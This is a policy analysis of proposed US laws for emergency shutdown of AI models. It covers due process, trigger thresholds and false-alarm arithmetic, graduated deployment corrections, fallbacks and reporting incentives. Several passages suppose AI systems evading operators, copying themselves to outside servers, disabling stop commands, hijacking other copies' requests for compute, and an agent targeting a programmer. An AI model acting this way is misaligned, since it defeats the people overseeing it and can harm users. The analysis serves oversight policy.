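To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, if a new finding on current facts supports each renewal.

The finding must also include a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any, and doing so creates more work. For example, a Secretary who publishes a good test for pathogen risks would have to run it before every relevant final order. Congress could remove this incentive not to publish by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

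If the Secretary has not ruled on the developer's application by day 45, the provisional order lapses, no final order is possible, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. No other federal official, including the President, could step in, because section 8 would be the only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. These limits protect developers from repeated temporary orders, but they could also allow the pathogen model back online because a hearing officer was slow. Allowing a single ten-day extension with a judge's approval would make that less likely.

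The rules on ending an order are the strongest part of the procedure. Every order must state the criteria for its rescission and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or in part, once the developer meets those criteria or the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer applies for rescission, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. None of these rules existed in the Fable 5 case. However, the bill does not require the criteria to be measurable. Engineers could tell when they had met a criterion such as "until the filter blocks at least 995 of 1,000 test requests written by people who did not build it", but the bill would also accept "until adequate safeguards are in place", which would give them no clear way to tell.

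### What "imminent" means

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" describes the risk rather than the harm, so a model that might help someone release a pathogen in three years already poses a present risk. Read literally, the definition makes every existing catastrophic risk imminent, however distant the harm.

A court would probably resist that reading, since judges try to give each word some effect and the section is headed "Emergency orders". But the Secretary interprets the definition first, and a judge might not consider it for weeks.

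Mining law has a better definition of urgency. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, an inspector can stop work at a mine if a condition could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct the condition. This test compares the time until the harm with the time needed for a repair, and people can estimate both.

The mining test would need one change to work for AI. In the pathogen case, a skilled user might need eight months to get from the model's advice to a release, and the developer might need four days to build the filter. On those figures, the danger is not imminent under the test. But a user who copies the instructions before the filter is in place still has them afterwards. A drafter could therefore define an imminent risk as one that "could reasonably be expected to cause the harm, or make it impossible to prevent, before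 the developer can remove the danger by other means".

Under that definition, the Secretary would need a demonstration reproduced by independent testers, a check that no public source gives the same help, a rough estimate of how many people could use the model during those four days, and a realistic date for the filter.

### The AI Kill Switch Act's procedure

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the AI Kill Switch Act as covering models that "the government deems too dangerous". The U.S. House of Representatives text is narrower because it requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The testers' discovery, however alarming, would therefore not support an order.

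Once an incident has happened, the Secretary can act much faster than under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not have to warn the company or show it any evidence. The company then has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration. If an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, as Lutnick's letter did, the petition would be due on Sunday. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

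| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary must decide | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
| Chance to respond beforehand | Yes, unless the risk is too imminent | None |
| Company's first challenge | Hearing, if it applies within 10 days | Petition within 48 hours |
| If the Secretary never answers | The order lapses | The petition fails |
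| Access to a court | After a final order, apart from some constitutional claims | From the start, for 60 days |
| End of the order | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order | No date |
| Highest fine for disobeying | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |

The cruder bill gives companies earlier access to a judge. A company can petition the federal appeals court in Washington on the day it receives the order, and the text does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. But the bill does not require the Secretary to compile a record of the evidence, so the judges might have little to examine. It also sets no standard for their review, so they would probably apply the usual test in US administrative law, which is whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious.

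A company accused of breaking the bill's rules gets notice and a hearing before the Secretary can fine it, but gets neither before a shutdown, which could cost it far more. Congress may have good reason to put speed first when a model is out of control, but that does not explain why the company has no right to a hearing afterwards.

The bill's exception for technical defects could delay an emergency shutdown. A "technical defect" is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters probably had late paperwork in mind, but the clause as written could also cover a stop command that fails. A model might then run for four weeks after a shutdown order without the company having broken the law. The clause should exclude failures to carry out an order.

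### "Credible reason" and "serious and immediate danger"

A California report of November 2026 proposes an emergency power that the state could use if it had a "credible reason" to believe a threat was imminent and the company could not or would not deal with the threat itself. An order would stay in force pending review.

"Credible" describes the reason for a belief but leaves open how likely or how large the threat must be. An anonymous claim that a model is dangerous would not be a credible reason. A reliable tester's recording of the model producing the pathogen steps probably would be, even if the steps later turned out not to work. US asylum law defines "credible fear" as a significant possibility that the applicant could establish eligibility for asylum. California could similarly require a "significant possibility" that the threat is real, and specify the harm.

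The condition about the company is a useful safeguard because it gives the developer the first chance to act, but it would still cause disputes. The developer in the example is willing to act and says it can, but the testers think the filter will fail. Officials would have to wait for the failure or decide that the company "cannot" act because its plan is bad. "Will not" also implies that somebody asked and the company refused, which is what the two sides dispute about Fable 5. A written request with a deadline would settle both points, because the state could step in if the company had not removed the danger by, for example, noon on Thursday.

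An order that stays in force "pending review" lasts until the review ends, so the reviewer's deadline matters as much as the test for issuing the order.

In a press release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, uses the phrase "serious and immediate danger" to describe a "targeted emergency authority". The press release also promises due process. A court would apply the bill's wording rather than a sponsor's description of it, but the phrase would make a fairly strict test. "Immediate" suggests that harm is under way or about to begin, as when an agent is already inside a hospital's network. The pathogen model might not qualify, since any release is months away.

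Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the emergency power would start before most of the bill's other measures. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. These evaluators would be an excellent source of evidence, but if they are among the measures that take effect only after 18 months, the Secretary of Commerce would have the power to halt models before their evidence was available. Some evidence may come from external safety auditors, since the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them.

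Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations to test advanced models and would require approval before release. A model would stay unavailable while officials decided whether to approve it, so the company would have a strong reason to supply evidence quickly. Under an emergency power, the model stays available until officials issue an order, so the company may gain by supplying evidence slowly. An approval could still turn out to be wrong, and a government that wanted to withdraw it would face most of the same questions about urgency and proof.

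### Events that must be reported but cannot support an order

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report any "critical safety incident", which includes stolen model weights, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception of the developer. Even when one occurs, the Secretary must find a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the bill's casualty or damage thresholds before issuing an emergency order.

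That gap between reporting and suspension makes sense for stolen weights, because suspending the developer's own service would cut off its customers and leave the thief's copy running. It is harder to defend for loss of control. If an agent evades its operator for a weekend, copies itself to three outside servers and harms nobody, the developer must report it. But the Secretary can halt the model only by connecting the escape to a possible disaster with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage.

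The bill provides an intermediate step for the largest developers. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce Department official, can require a fresh assessment of the developer's safety measures. If the verification organisation then finds an imminent catastrophic risk, its report could provide the evidence that the incident alone did not. Smaller frontier developers do not have to retain such an organisation, so the Secretary would need to find that evidence another way.

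The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same list of incidents for reports and orders, which avoids a gap between the two. However, if engineers discovered that their model could disable its own stop command, the company would not have to report it, and the Secretary could not act on it, until the model did so outside a test.

### Whom and what an order binds

An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A cloud company that kept serving the pathogen model for the developer after reading the order would also be in breach.

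The order also covers modified versions of the model unless it provides otherwise, including versions that the developer has fine-tuned (trained further), merged with another model, or compressed by storing the weights less precisely. Without this rule, a developer could train the model briefly, rename it and put it back on sale.

A further rule covers derived models, meaning those trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often train a small, cheap model on a larger model's answers, and the small one can acquire dangerous capabilities this way. "In substantial part" could be hard to apply. A new model might get only 3% of its training text from the restricted model, but that 3% could include all of its training text about pathogens. The order would also cover a derived model that only translates recipes, even though it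 poses no danger. A drafter could instead call for tests of whether the new model has the capability that led to the order.

The rule on derived models covers only those developed after the order arrives. A small model that the developer finished the week before would stay available until the Secretary amended the order to name it.

The order does little to stop others from running released weights. Suppose the developer published the pathogen model's weights in the spring, and a university in Toronto and a start-up in Texas downloaded them. The order applies to the model, but it binds only the developer and those working with the developer. The university and the start-up are neither, so both could lawfully keep running their copies.

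The Secretary could not send them orders of their own, because section 8 orders go to "frontier developers", meaning organisations that have trained a frontier model or begun to. Running somebody else's model does not count as training, but fine-tuning it might, because the bill counts the original training run towards a modified model's total computing power. The Texas start-up might therefore become a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning. It could argue that it used only a tiny fraction of that computing power itself, and the definition does not clearly settle the question.

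The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar difficulty because it would require companies to be able to shut their technology down, which no developer can do to a copy on a stranger's computer. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how a company makes its weights available when updating the definitions of the covered companies and technology, but it does not address copies already in circulation. Small organisations that run such copies would usually fall below its $500 million revenue test. As TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* points out, a capability may already have spread by the time a government has legal authority to halt it. The most important decision about open weights comes before publication, which is an argument for the MONITOR Act's approach.

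### Vagueness and due process

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The two House bills are fairly clear about who would give the order, since each names a Secretary. The FRONTIER Act also requires the order to specify what it shuts off. Both bills are weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, which could become a constitutional problem.

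A US court can strike down a law under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process if the law is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court held that economic regulation faces a less strict vagueness test, partly because businesses can study a law and seek clarification before they act.

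An emergency order also solves much of the notice problem, because a developer can break section 8 only after being ordered to stop, and by then it knows what it must do. Under the FRONTIER Act, only wilful violations can lead to prison, for up to ten years. A challenge over fair notice would therefore be difficult. A developer would have a stronger argument that "present or impending" leaves the Secretary free to halt almost any powerful model and spare its rivals.

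The reporting duty in the AI Kill Switch Act is more open to challenge, because a company could reasonably say it did not know the law applied. The company must decide for itself, without notice from an official, whether a "loss-of-control scenario" has happened, and that depends on the word "goal", which the Act does not define. If it fails to report, it risks a fine of up to $2 million a day.

Due process also generally requires the government to hear from a business before closing it, but courts allow exceptions in emergencies if a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld mine inspectors' power to stop work without a prior hearing. The mining law defined the danger quite specifically, and an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

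Neither bill fully matches the mining law. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for an answer within five days, but it counts silence as an answer and doesn't provide a hearing. The FRONTIER Act provides a hearing with access to the evidence, but the developer might wait 30 days for a ruling, and the act defines danger more loosely than the mining law does. The government could reply that frontier models are harder to assess than mines and could do far more damage. That is a good argument for allowing a few extra days, but perhaps not a month.

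Customers have fewer rights than developers under both procedures. A hospital that loses its triage assistant cannot apply for a hearing under the FRONTIER Act or file a petition under the AI Kill Switch Act, although it may know more than anyone else about how the shutdown affects patients. The law could at least require the Secretary to consider written statements from major users before making an order final.

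### Orders against disfavoured companies

An official who can halt a company's main product can also threaten to halt it. TechRound reports that a federal judge found that the Pentagon had probably retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech when it tried to blacklist the company under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Abuse is therefore a practical concern, and a vague emergency power would be easier to misuse than most procurement laws.

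Several parts of the FRONTIER Act would make abuse harder. The Secretary would have to send Congress each order within three days, publish final orders, and disclose the evidence to the developer. A Secretary who halted one model but not similar ones would leave a written record of the reasons.

No court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, so if the Secretary never issues a final order, no court can review the provisional one. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A provisional order of the same length could take a product away from its customers, force concessions from the company and lapse without a judge ever seeing the evidence. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, although the developer could presumably reveal that it had received one.

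The bill's exception for constitutional claims is narrow. It preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company claiming that an order punishes it for criticising the government might not qualify, because it objects to how the Secretary used the section, not to the section itself. A judge might still hear the case, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress had made that intention clear. Congress could remove the doubt by also preserving claims that "an order issued under this section" is unconstitutional.

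The exclusivity rule also has a gap. It bars officials from using other laws to restrict a model only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of their reason. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and avoid section 8, including its deadlines, hearing and published findings. The developer would have to persuade a court that the stated reason was not the real one.

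### Acting before review

The argument for letting officials order a shutdown before proving the danger to a judge is that some harm is irreversible, and the proof might come only after the damage. If an agent is copying itself to outside servers, investigators will have more copies to find with each hour of delay. If a public model is giving out pathogen instructions, nobody can recall the ones it gives out before a hearing. By contrast, a company shut down by mistake can restart its service and may be able to recover some of its losses.

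That argument is convincing for the first hours or days, and it supports issuing an order before a hearing, on evidence too weak for a permanent order. It does not support preventing judicial review for 45 days, because a judge can hear the case while the order keeps the model off.

A US federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger requires it. Such an order normally expires after 14 days. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary's order last three times as long without a judge's approval.

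The best argument for the longer period is that judges lack the expertise to assess a frontier model in two weeks and might release a dangerous one by mistake. The Commerce Department will understand the model better than a court. But early review could be limited to whether the Secretary has evidence from someone qualified to give it, whether the order covers more than that evidence supports, and whether the Secretary is treating similar models the same way. With access to any classified material, a judge could probably check those points within a week of the order and leave scientific questions, such as whether the pathogen steps work, for the hearing.

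## False alarms, missed cases and lesser measures

Even if a judge reviews every order within a week, officials will shut down some safe systems and leave some dangerous ones running. A false alarm occurs when a trigger's conditions are met but no shutdown is needed, and a missed case occurs when a shutdown is needed but the conditions are not met. Making a trigger easier to meet usually produces more false alarms and fewer missed cases, so a drafter has to decide how many of each to accept. The choice depends on how rare dangerous systems are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

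### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 AI systems for a year, and ten of them are dangerous. The regulator's trigger catches 95% of the dangerous systems and wrongly fires on only 2% of the rest. On average, the year looks like this:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| Trigger stays silent | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |
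| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of about 209 alarms are real, or 4.5%, even though the trigger catches 95% of dangerous systems. Because there are 999 safe systems for every dangerous one, a 2% error rate among the safe ones produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the number of dangerous systems, which nobody knows in advance. If there were 100 of them, 32% of alarms would be real, but if there were only one, about 0.5% would be.

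A second test removes most of the false alarms. If the regulator retests all 209 systems with an equally accurate test, about nine dangerous systems and four safe ones will fail again, so 69% of the remaining alarms are real. However, retesting also adds about one missed case every two years. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests use the same badly worded questions, a safe system that fails the first will probably fail the second too.

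### When to act on a doubtful alarm

It can still be right to shut a system down when the alarm is probably false. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous and *C* the cost of a needless shutdown. Let *L* be the loss that a shutdown would prevent if the system were dangerous, after subtracting the cost of the shutdown itself. Shutting down saves *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile on average if

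*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a needless shutdown costs $50 million and a necessary one prevents a $5 billion loss, shutting a system down is worthwhile when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. A 4.5% chance is well above that threshold. A regulator that shut down all 209 systems would waste about $10 billion on the safe ones and prevent $47.5 billion in losses.

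If the preventable loss is only $500 million, the threshold rises to 50/550, or about 9%. The same 209 shutdowns would still waste $10 billion but would prevent only $4.75 billion in losses, so the regulator should not act on these alarms alone. Doing so would be worthwhile only if the false alarm rate fell from 2% to below about 0.95%.

A looser trigger can cost more than it saves, even with $5 billion at stake. Suppose it would catch 99% of dangerous systems instead of 95% but would fire on 5% of safe ones. It would prevent another $2 billion in losses on average, but the extra needless shutdowns would cost about $15 billion.

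The formula assumes that a dangerous system will certainly cause the loss unless someone stops it, and that a shutdown prevents the whole loss. If outsiders already have copies of the model, a shutdown prevents less. The formula also assumes that the official must decide at once. If a second test takes a day and the danger is a month away, it is better to wait for the result. *C* has to include customers' losses as well as the developer's, such as those from the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline.

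A more basic objection is that averages are a poor guide to catastrophes. A society might reasonably give up more than the average loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from. That would justify acting at a lower probability than the formula gives, though how much lower is a political choice.

A drafter can use this reasoning without putting the formula in a statute. The FRONTIER Act requires the same "adequate evidence" for a provisional order whether the feared disaster would kill 60 people or six million. A more sensible standard would allow weaker evidence as the possible harm increases, and require stronger evidence when a shutdown would itself endanger people.

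### How lesser measures change the threshold

A lesser measure usually costs less than a shutdown, so weaker evidence can justify it. Suppose the regulator can have one capability switched off, such as running code. If the system is safe, this wastes $2 million instead of $50 million. If the system is dangerous, it saves 60% as much as a shutdown would. The same kind of calculation gives these thresholds:

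| Best response | If a shutdown would save $500 million | If a shutdown would save $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Below 0.7% | Below 0.07% |
| Switch off the capability | 0.7% to 19% | 0.07% to 2.3% |
| Shut the system down | Above 19% | Above 2.3% |

At a 4.5% chance of danger, the regulator should switch off the capability in the $500 million case and shut the system down in the $5 billion case. Having a lesser measure available also raises the threshold for a shutdown, from 9% to 19% in the first case and from 1% to 2.3% in the second, because a shutdown then has to be better than that measure as well as better than doing nothing. An official who orders a shutdown should therefore have to explain why a lesser measure would not be enough.

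O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a range of such steps for developers that control access to their models. They recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act also refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", but the U.S. House of Representatives text makes only some of the steps compulsory:

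| Kind of correction | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocking some users, or admitting only approved ones | Companies must be able to suspend an account, user or "use pattern" |
| Limiting frequency | Capping the number of prompts per hour | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Restricting capabilities | Filtering outputs, limiting autonomy, preventing further training by users | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
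| Restricting uses | Banning high-stakes applications, cutting off web browsing | Partly covered by "use pattern" and restrictions on capabilities |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, cutting the power, destroying the model | Companies must be able to shut the technology down |

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, describes the bill as seeking a graduated response. The article states that developers would have to be able to throttle, or slow down, their systems, but the bill requires only that the Secretary of Homeland Security consider making them do so. If the Secretary decided against it, a company could lawfully build only the means to cut off users or shut everything down. The Secretary could still order throttling in an emergency, since the list of permitted actions is open-ended, but the company might have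 no way to do it. Bhargava expects opposition because these controls are costly to build. That cost is a reason to specify which controls are required before companies design their systems.

The bill requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". These words cover the danger (*L* and *p* in the formula) but not the harm that the order itself would do (*C*). The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for individual orders. Adding "and to the harm that the action would itself cause" would fix this.

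A company under an order must also preserve the model's weights and its operating records. This limits the harm from a false alarm, because the company can restart a model that turns out to be safe. It could not do so if it had destroyed the model, which is the most extreme step that O'Brien and colleagues list.

The right lesser measure depends on the danger. Limiting prompts per hour could slow a disinformation campaign that needs thousands of posts, but it would do little about a pathogen recipe that fits in one answer. A filter would work better against the recipe. A measure that looks mild can be severe for some customers. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a developer reduces how much text a model can take in at once, longer prompts stop working. For a law firm that uses the model to review 200-page contracts, this would have the same effect as a shutdown.

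A measure short of shutdown can also fail. In one invented scenario, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions at one in the morning. Once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who keep getting odd answers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone is tampering with users' requests, and the team leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. The tampering turns out to come from one copy of the model, which was hijacking requests to other copies to get more computing power. The automatic rule limited the damage while people investigated, and the team leader already had the authority to go further. A clause that provides for lesser measures should specify how to limit damage during an investigation, who may order a stronger measure, and how long an unsuccessful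 measure can run before a stronger one replaces it.

### Fallback for services that depend on the model

Cutting off an ambulance service's dispatch assistant could kill people even if the assistant was dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and their safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback in advance. The customer might keep its access while others lose theirs, or switch to an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. They suggest writing this into contracts and contacting these customers first when a restriction begins. The contracts should also exempt emergency restrictions from any guarantee of continuous service, so that a developer doesn't put a dangerous model back online to avoid paying compensation.

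The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider measures such as moving to "a backup system or an earlier version", but it does not require customers to have either. The duty to notify users starts only after an order is issued, which may be too late for a dispatch room to find extra staff.

Each fallback has its own weakness. An earlier model may share the fault, so the developer in the one-in-the-morning scenario refuses to bring one back without testing it first. If essential customers are exempted, attackers could break into their accounts, and a company in another scenario decides against keeping approved customers connected for this reason. Human operators are the safest fallback only if they still know how to do the work. A dispatch room that has used the assistant for three years may have nobody left who can run a busy night without it.

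A clause could require safety-critical customers to run without the system for one shift every six months and record what went wrong. This would cost something every year, but it would lower *C* for every later alarm. It would also give officials an estimate of the effects of a shutdown, which they would otherwise have to guess during an emergency.

### Eight criteria tested on ten incidents

The base-rate example assumes that we know how often a trigger is right, but there is little evidence about this for real AI triggers. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) made a start in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* by writing eight criteria of their own and applying them to ten documented incidents.

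The criteria form a flowchart that sorts incidents into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within scope. The third escalates a few kinds of incident immediately, without proof of harm, and the fourth groups incidents that share a root cause. The rest cover the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, so "discard" does not show that a shutdown would have been wrong.

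| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked spies use Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users make sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Russian-funded fake news campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
| Pro-Kremlin websites seed AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
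| Exposed database on an agent platform, Moltbook | Alert | Near miss |
| Agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Sign of wider risk, below the escalation thresholds |
| Alleged plot to use ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military AI selects targets | Discard | Outside scope |
| OpenAI allegedly does not report violent chats before a school shooting | Discard | AI not among the causes |

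The three discarded incidents show how much the opening definitions matter. Indian authorities disrupted the alleged ricin plot, but nobody confirmed that AI had helped, so the incident was discarded before the questions about danger. The school shooting failed the same test because AI did not contribute to the attack, though it might have helped detect the attacker. Military targeting was excluded because existing laws exempt it. Whether these are missed cases depends on the framework's purpose. A framework for finding dangerous models can reasonably leave out the shooting, but one for finding dangerous failures by AI companies should include it.

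The deepfakes and the psychological harm are harder to classify. Grok's users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, and OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Escalation requires a severity of at least four out of five. Individual images and conversations scored too low, so these cases met the criteria only when they were grouped. Even then, when Gomez and colleagues used the scale's written descriptions, neither case reached level four in any single category of harm. Both scored three in several categories, and the scale has no way to add those scores up. The "escalate" result therefore seems to rest on the researchers' judgement of the total harm, and another team could have rated both cases a three.

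It is similarly unclear why the spying case met the criterion for immediate escalation, which the paper summarises as help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control. Spies' misuse of a coding tool does not obviously fit any of these, unless "loss of developer control" includes users getting around a developer's restrictions.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that current laws would miss many such cases, mostly because the laws require confirmed harm or count each incident separately. They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. DORA uses several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption, and makes firms count incidents with the same root cause together.

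The researchers' most useful suggestion for drafters is to set a normal level for continuing harm and react to changes from it. If 0.07% of a chatbot's users are at risk every week, a trigger that fires whenever users are at risk will fire every week, and people will soon disregard it. A clause might instead apply, for instance, if the share of users at risk stayed above 0.1% for four weeks. But developers hold the data and define the risk factors differently, so someone else would have to standardise the categories first. Setting a baseline also means accepting whatever level of harm exists when measurement starts.

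The study covers ten incidents that the researchers chose and judged themselves, so it is more useful for finding weak definitions than for measuring accuracy. It also cannot give a false alarm rate, because every case was already a known or alleged incident. Finding that rate would require applying the criteria to a large sample of ordinary AI use and counting how often they were met.

### China's circuit breaker

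A trigger can also change the behaviour it measures. On 1 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts share trading when prices move too far. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if the index moved 7%.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the timings in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. Within seven minutes of trading resuming, it had fallen 7%. On 7 January it hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect"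 had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

Investors who expect trading to stop probably sell early because they could otherwise be stuck with falling shares for hours, and their selling pushes the index towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of index futures, contracts whose value follows the index. As the index fell towards a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely. They also examined an earlier period when the index moved far enough to have tripped the breaker, had one existed. In that period, closeness to the imaginary limit made no significant difference. This comparison is good evidence that the rule itself mattered, though it covers only a few days. The ordinary direction of prices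 and their general volatility did not change near the limit, so the effect was narrower than popular accounts suggest. Studies of other markets have had mixed results, and economists do not all agree that the effect occurred in China.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found in a theoretical model that volatility and trading rise as the market approaches a halt, and American data supported this. Hui Chen, one of the researchers, argues in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that China set its limit too close to the market's normal movements, and that regulators should look for direct signs of market malfunction as well as falling prices. In March 2020 the American circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days, although Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly.

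The comparison with AI holds only for some triggers. Selling shares moves the index, but worrying about a ten-death threshold does not cause a tenth death. A magnet effect is more likely when users can both see a trigger approaching and affect it. Suppose a coding service has to halt if 3% of requests fail within an hour, and a public status page shows 2.5%. Customers rush to finish their work, and the extra load causes enough failures to reach 3%. The drafter could avoid this by counting only failures at normal load, or by using a measure that customers cannot affect, such as whether the system obeys a stop command.

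China's two limits for halting trading were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors knew the second was near. Similarly, if a developer always starts with a public restriction and then shuts the system down, some users will copy whatever they can in between. That is harmless and even sensible for most customers, but it also gives someone collecting instructions for an attack time to get more of them. To prevent this, the first step should block the dangerous capability for everyone at once.

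### Incentives to report and to listen

Companies and their staff may also look less hard for problems or keep quiet about them. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies another reason not to report a covered incident, because the report gives the government grounds for a shutdown. Suppose a model earns $30 million a day and its developer expects a report to lead to an 18-day halt. Reporting would cost the developer $540 million in sales. The fine for not reporting is at most $2 million a day, so even if every day of silence counts as a violation, the fine would take at least 270 days to reach that amount, and the company pays only if somebody finds out. The fine alone might not persuade the company to report, though the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation might.

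Danish aviation offers evidence on how people respond to such risks. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. According to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007), the number of reports had fallen by 1998 to half its 1996 level. Denmark changed the law in 2001 to make reporting compulsory and confidential and to protect people who filed reports from prosecution. *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), an ICAO paper that Denmark presented, states that flight safety reports then rose by more than 75%. The reports also revealed many cases in which aircraft had risked straying onto runways.

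Denmark made reporting compulsory and safe at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. A hospital study, *Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing*, has the same problem. Reports of errors rose after managers stopped punishing them, but the hospital had also set up a quality team. The fall in Danish reports after 1997 is stronger evidence, because it followed a loss of confidentiality alone.

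The AI Kill Switch Act already includes some of the protections in the Danish law. It exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws, and the Secretary must consider voluntary disclosure of a violation when setting a fine. But it does not protect an individual engineer who reports an incident. Congress could add that protection without weakening the power to halt a model, since the Danish law protected people without guaranteeing that airlines could keep flying a faulty aircraft. Congress could also require the Secretary to try a lesser measure first when a company reports promptly, unless the danger is too urgent, and could raise the fine for concealment.

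Counting shutdowns against a company could be just as harmful. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns as a measure of a plant's performance. Around 2000, industry representatives worried that an operator might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand because it would spoil the plant's record. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) describes a six-month trial of a replacement measure. The commission rejected the replacement because it would probably have missed 13 of the 92 shutdowns in 2000 and did not resolve the worry. The document gives no example of an operator who hesitated, so the effect is plausible but unproven. Still, an AI regulator that counted OpenAI's pauses in 2026 against the company would give other developers a reason not to pause.

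The evidence is stronger that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore them. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care units call for any action, and links the others to late, inadequate or absent responses. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who silence or disable alarms. Hospital staff respond this way even though they are trained and their patients may die if they ignore a real alarm.

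An operator of a single AI system would be less likely to develop this habit. In the example of 10,000 systems, 209 alarms a year means each operator gets one about every 48 years, but the regulator gets four a week, and about 95% of them are false. After a few months, its staff might well treat the next one as routine.

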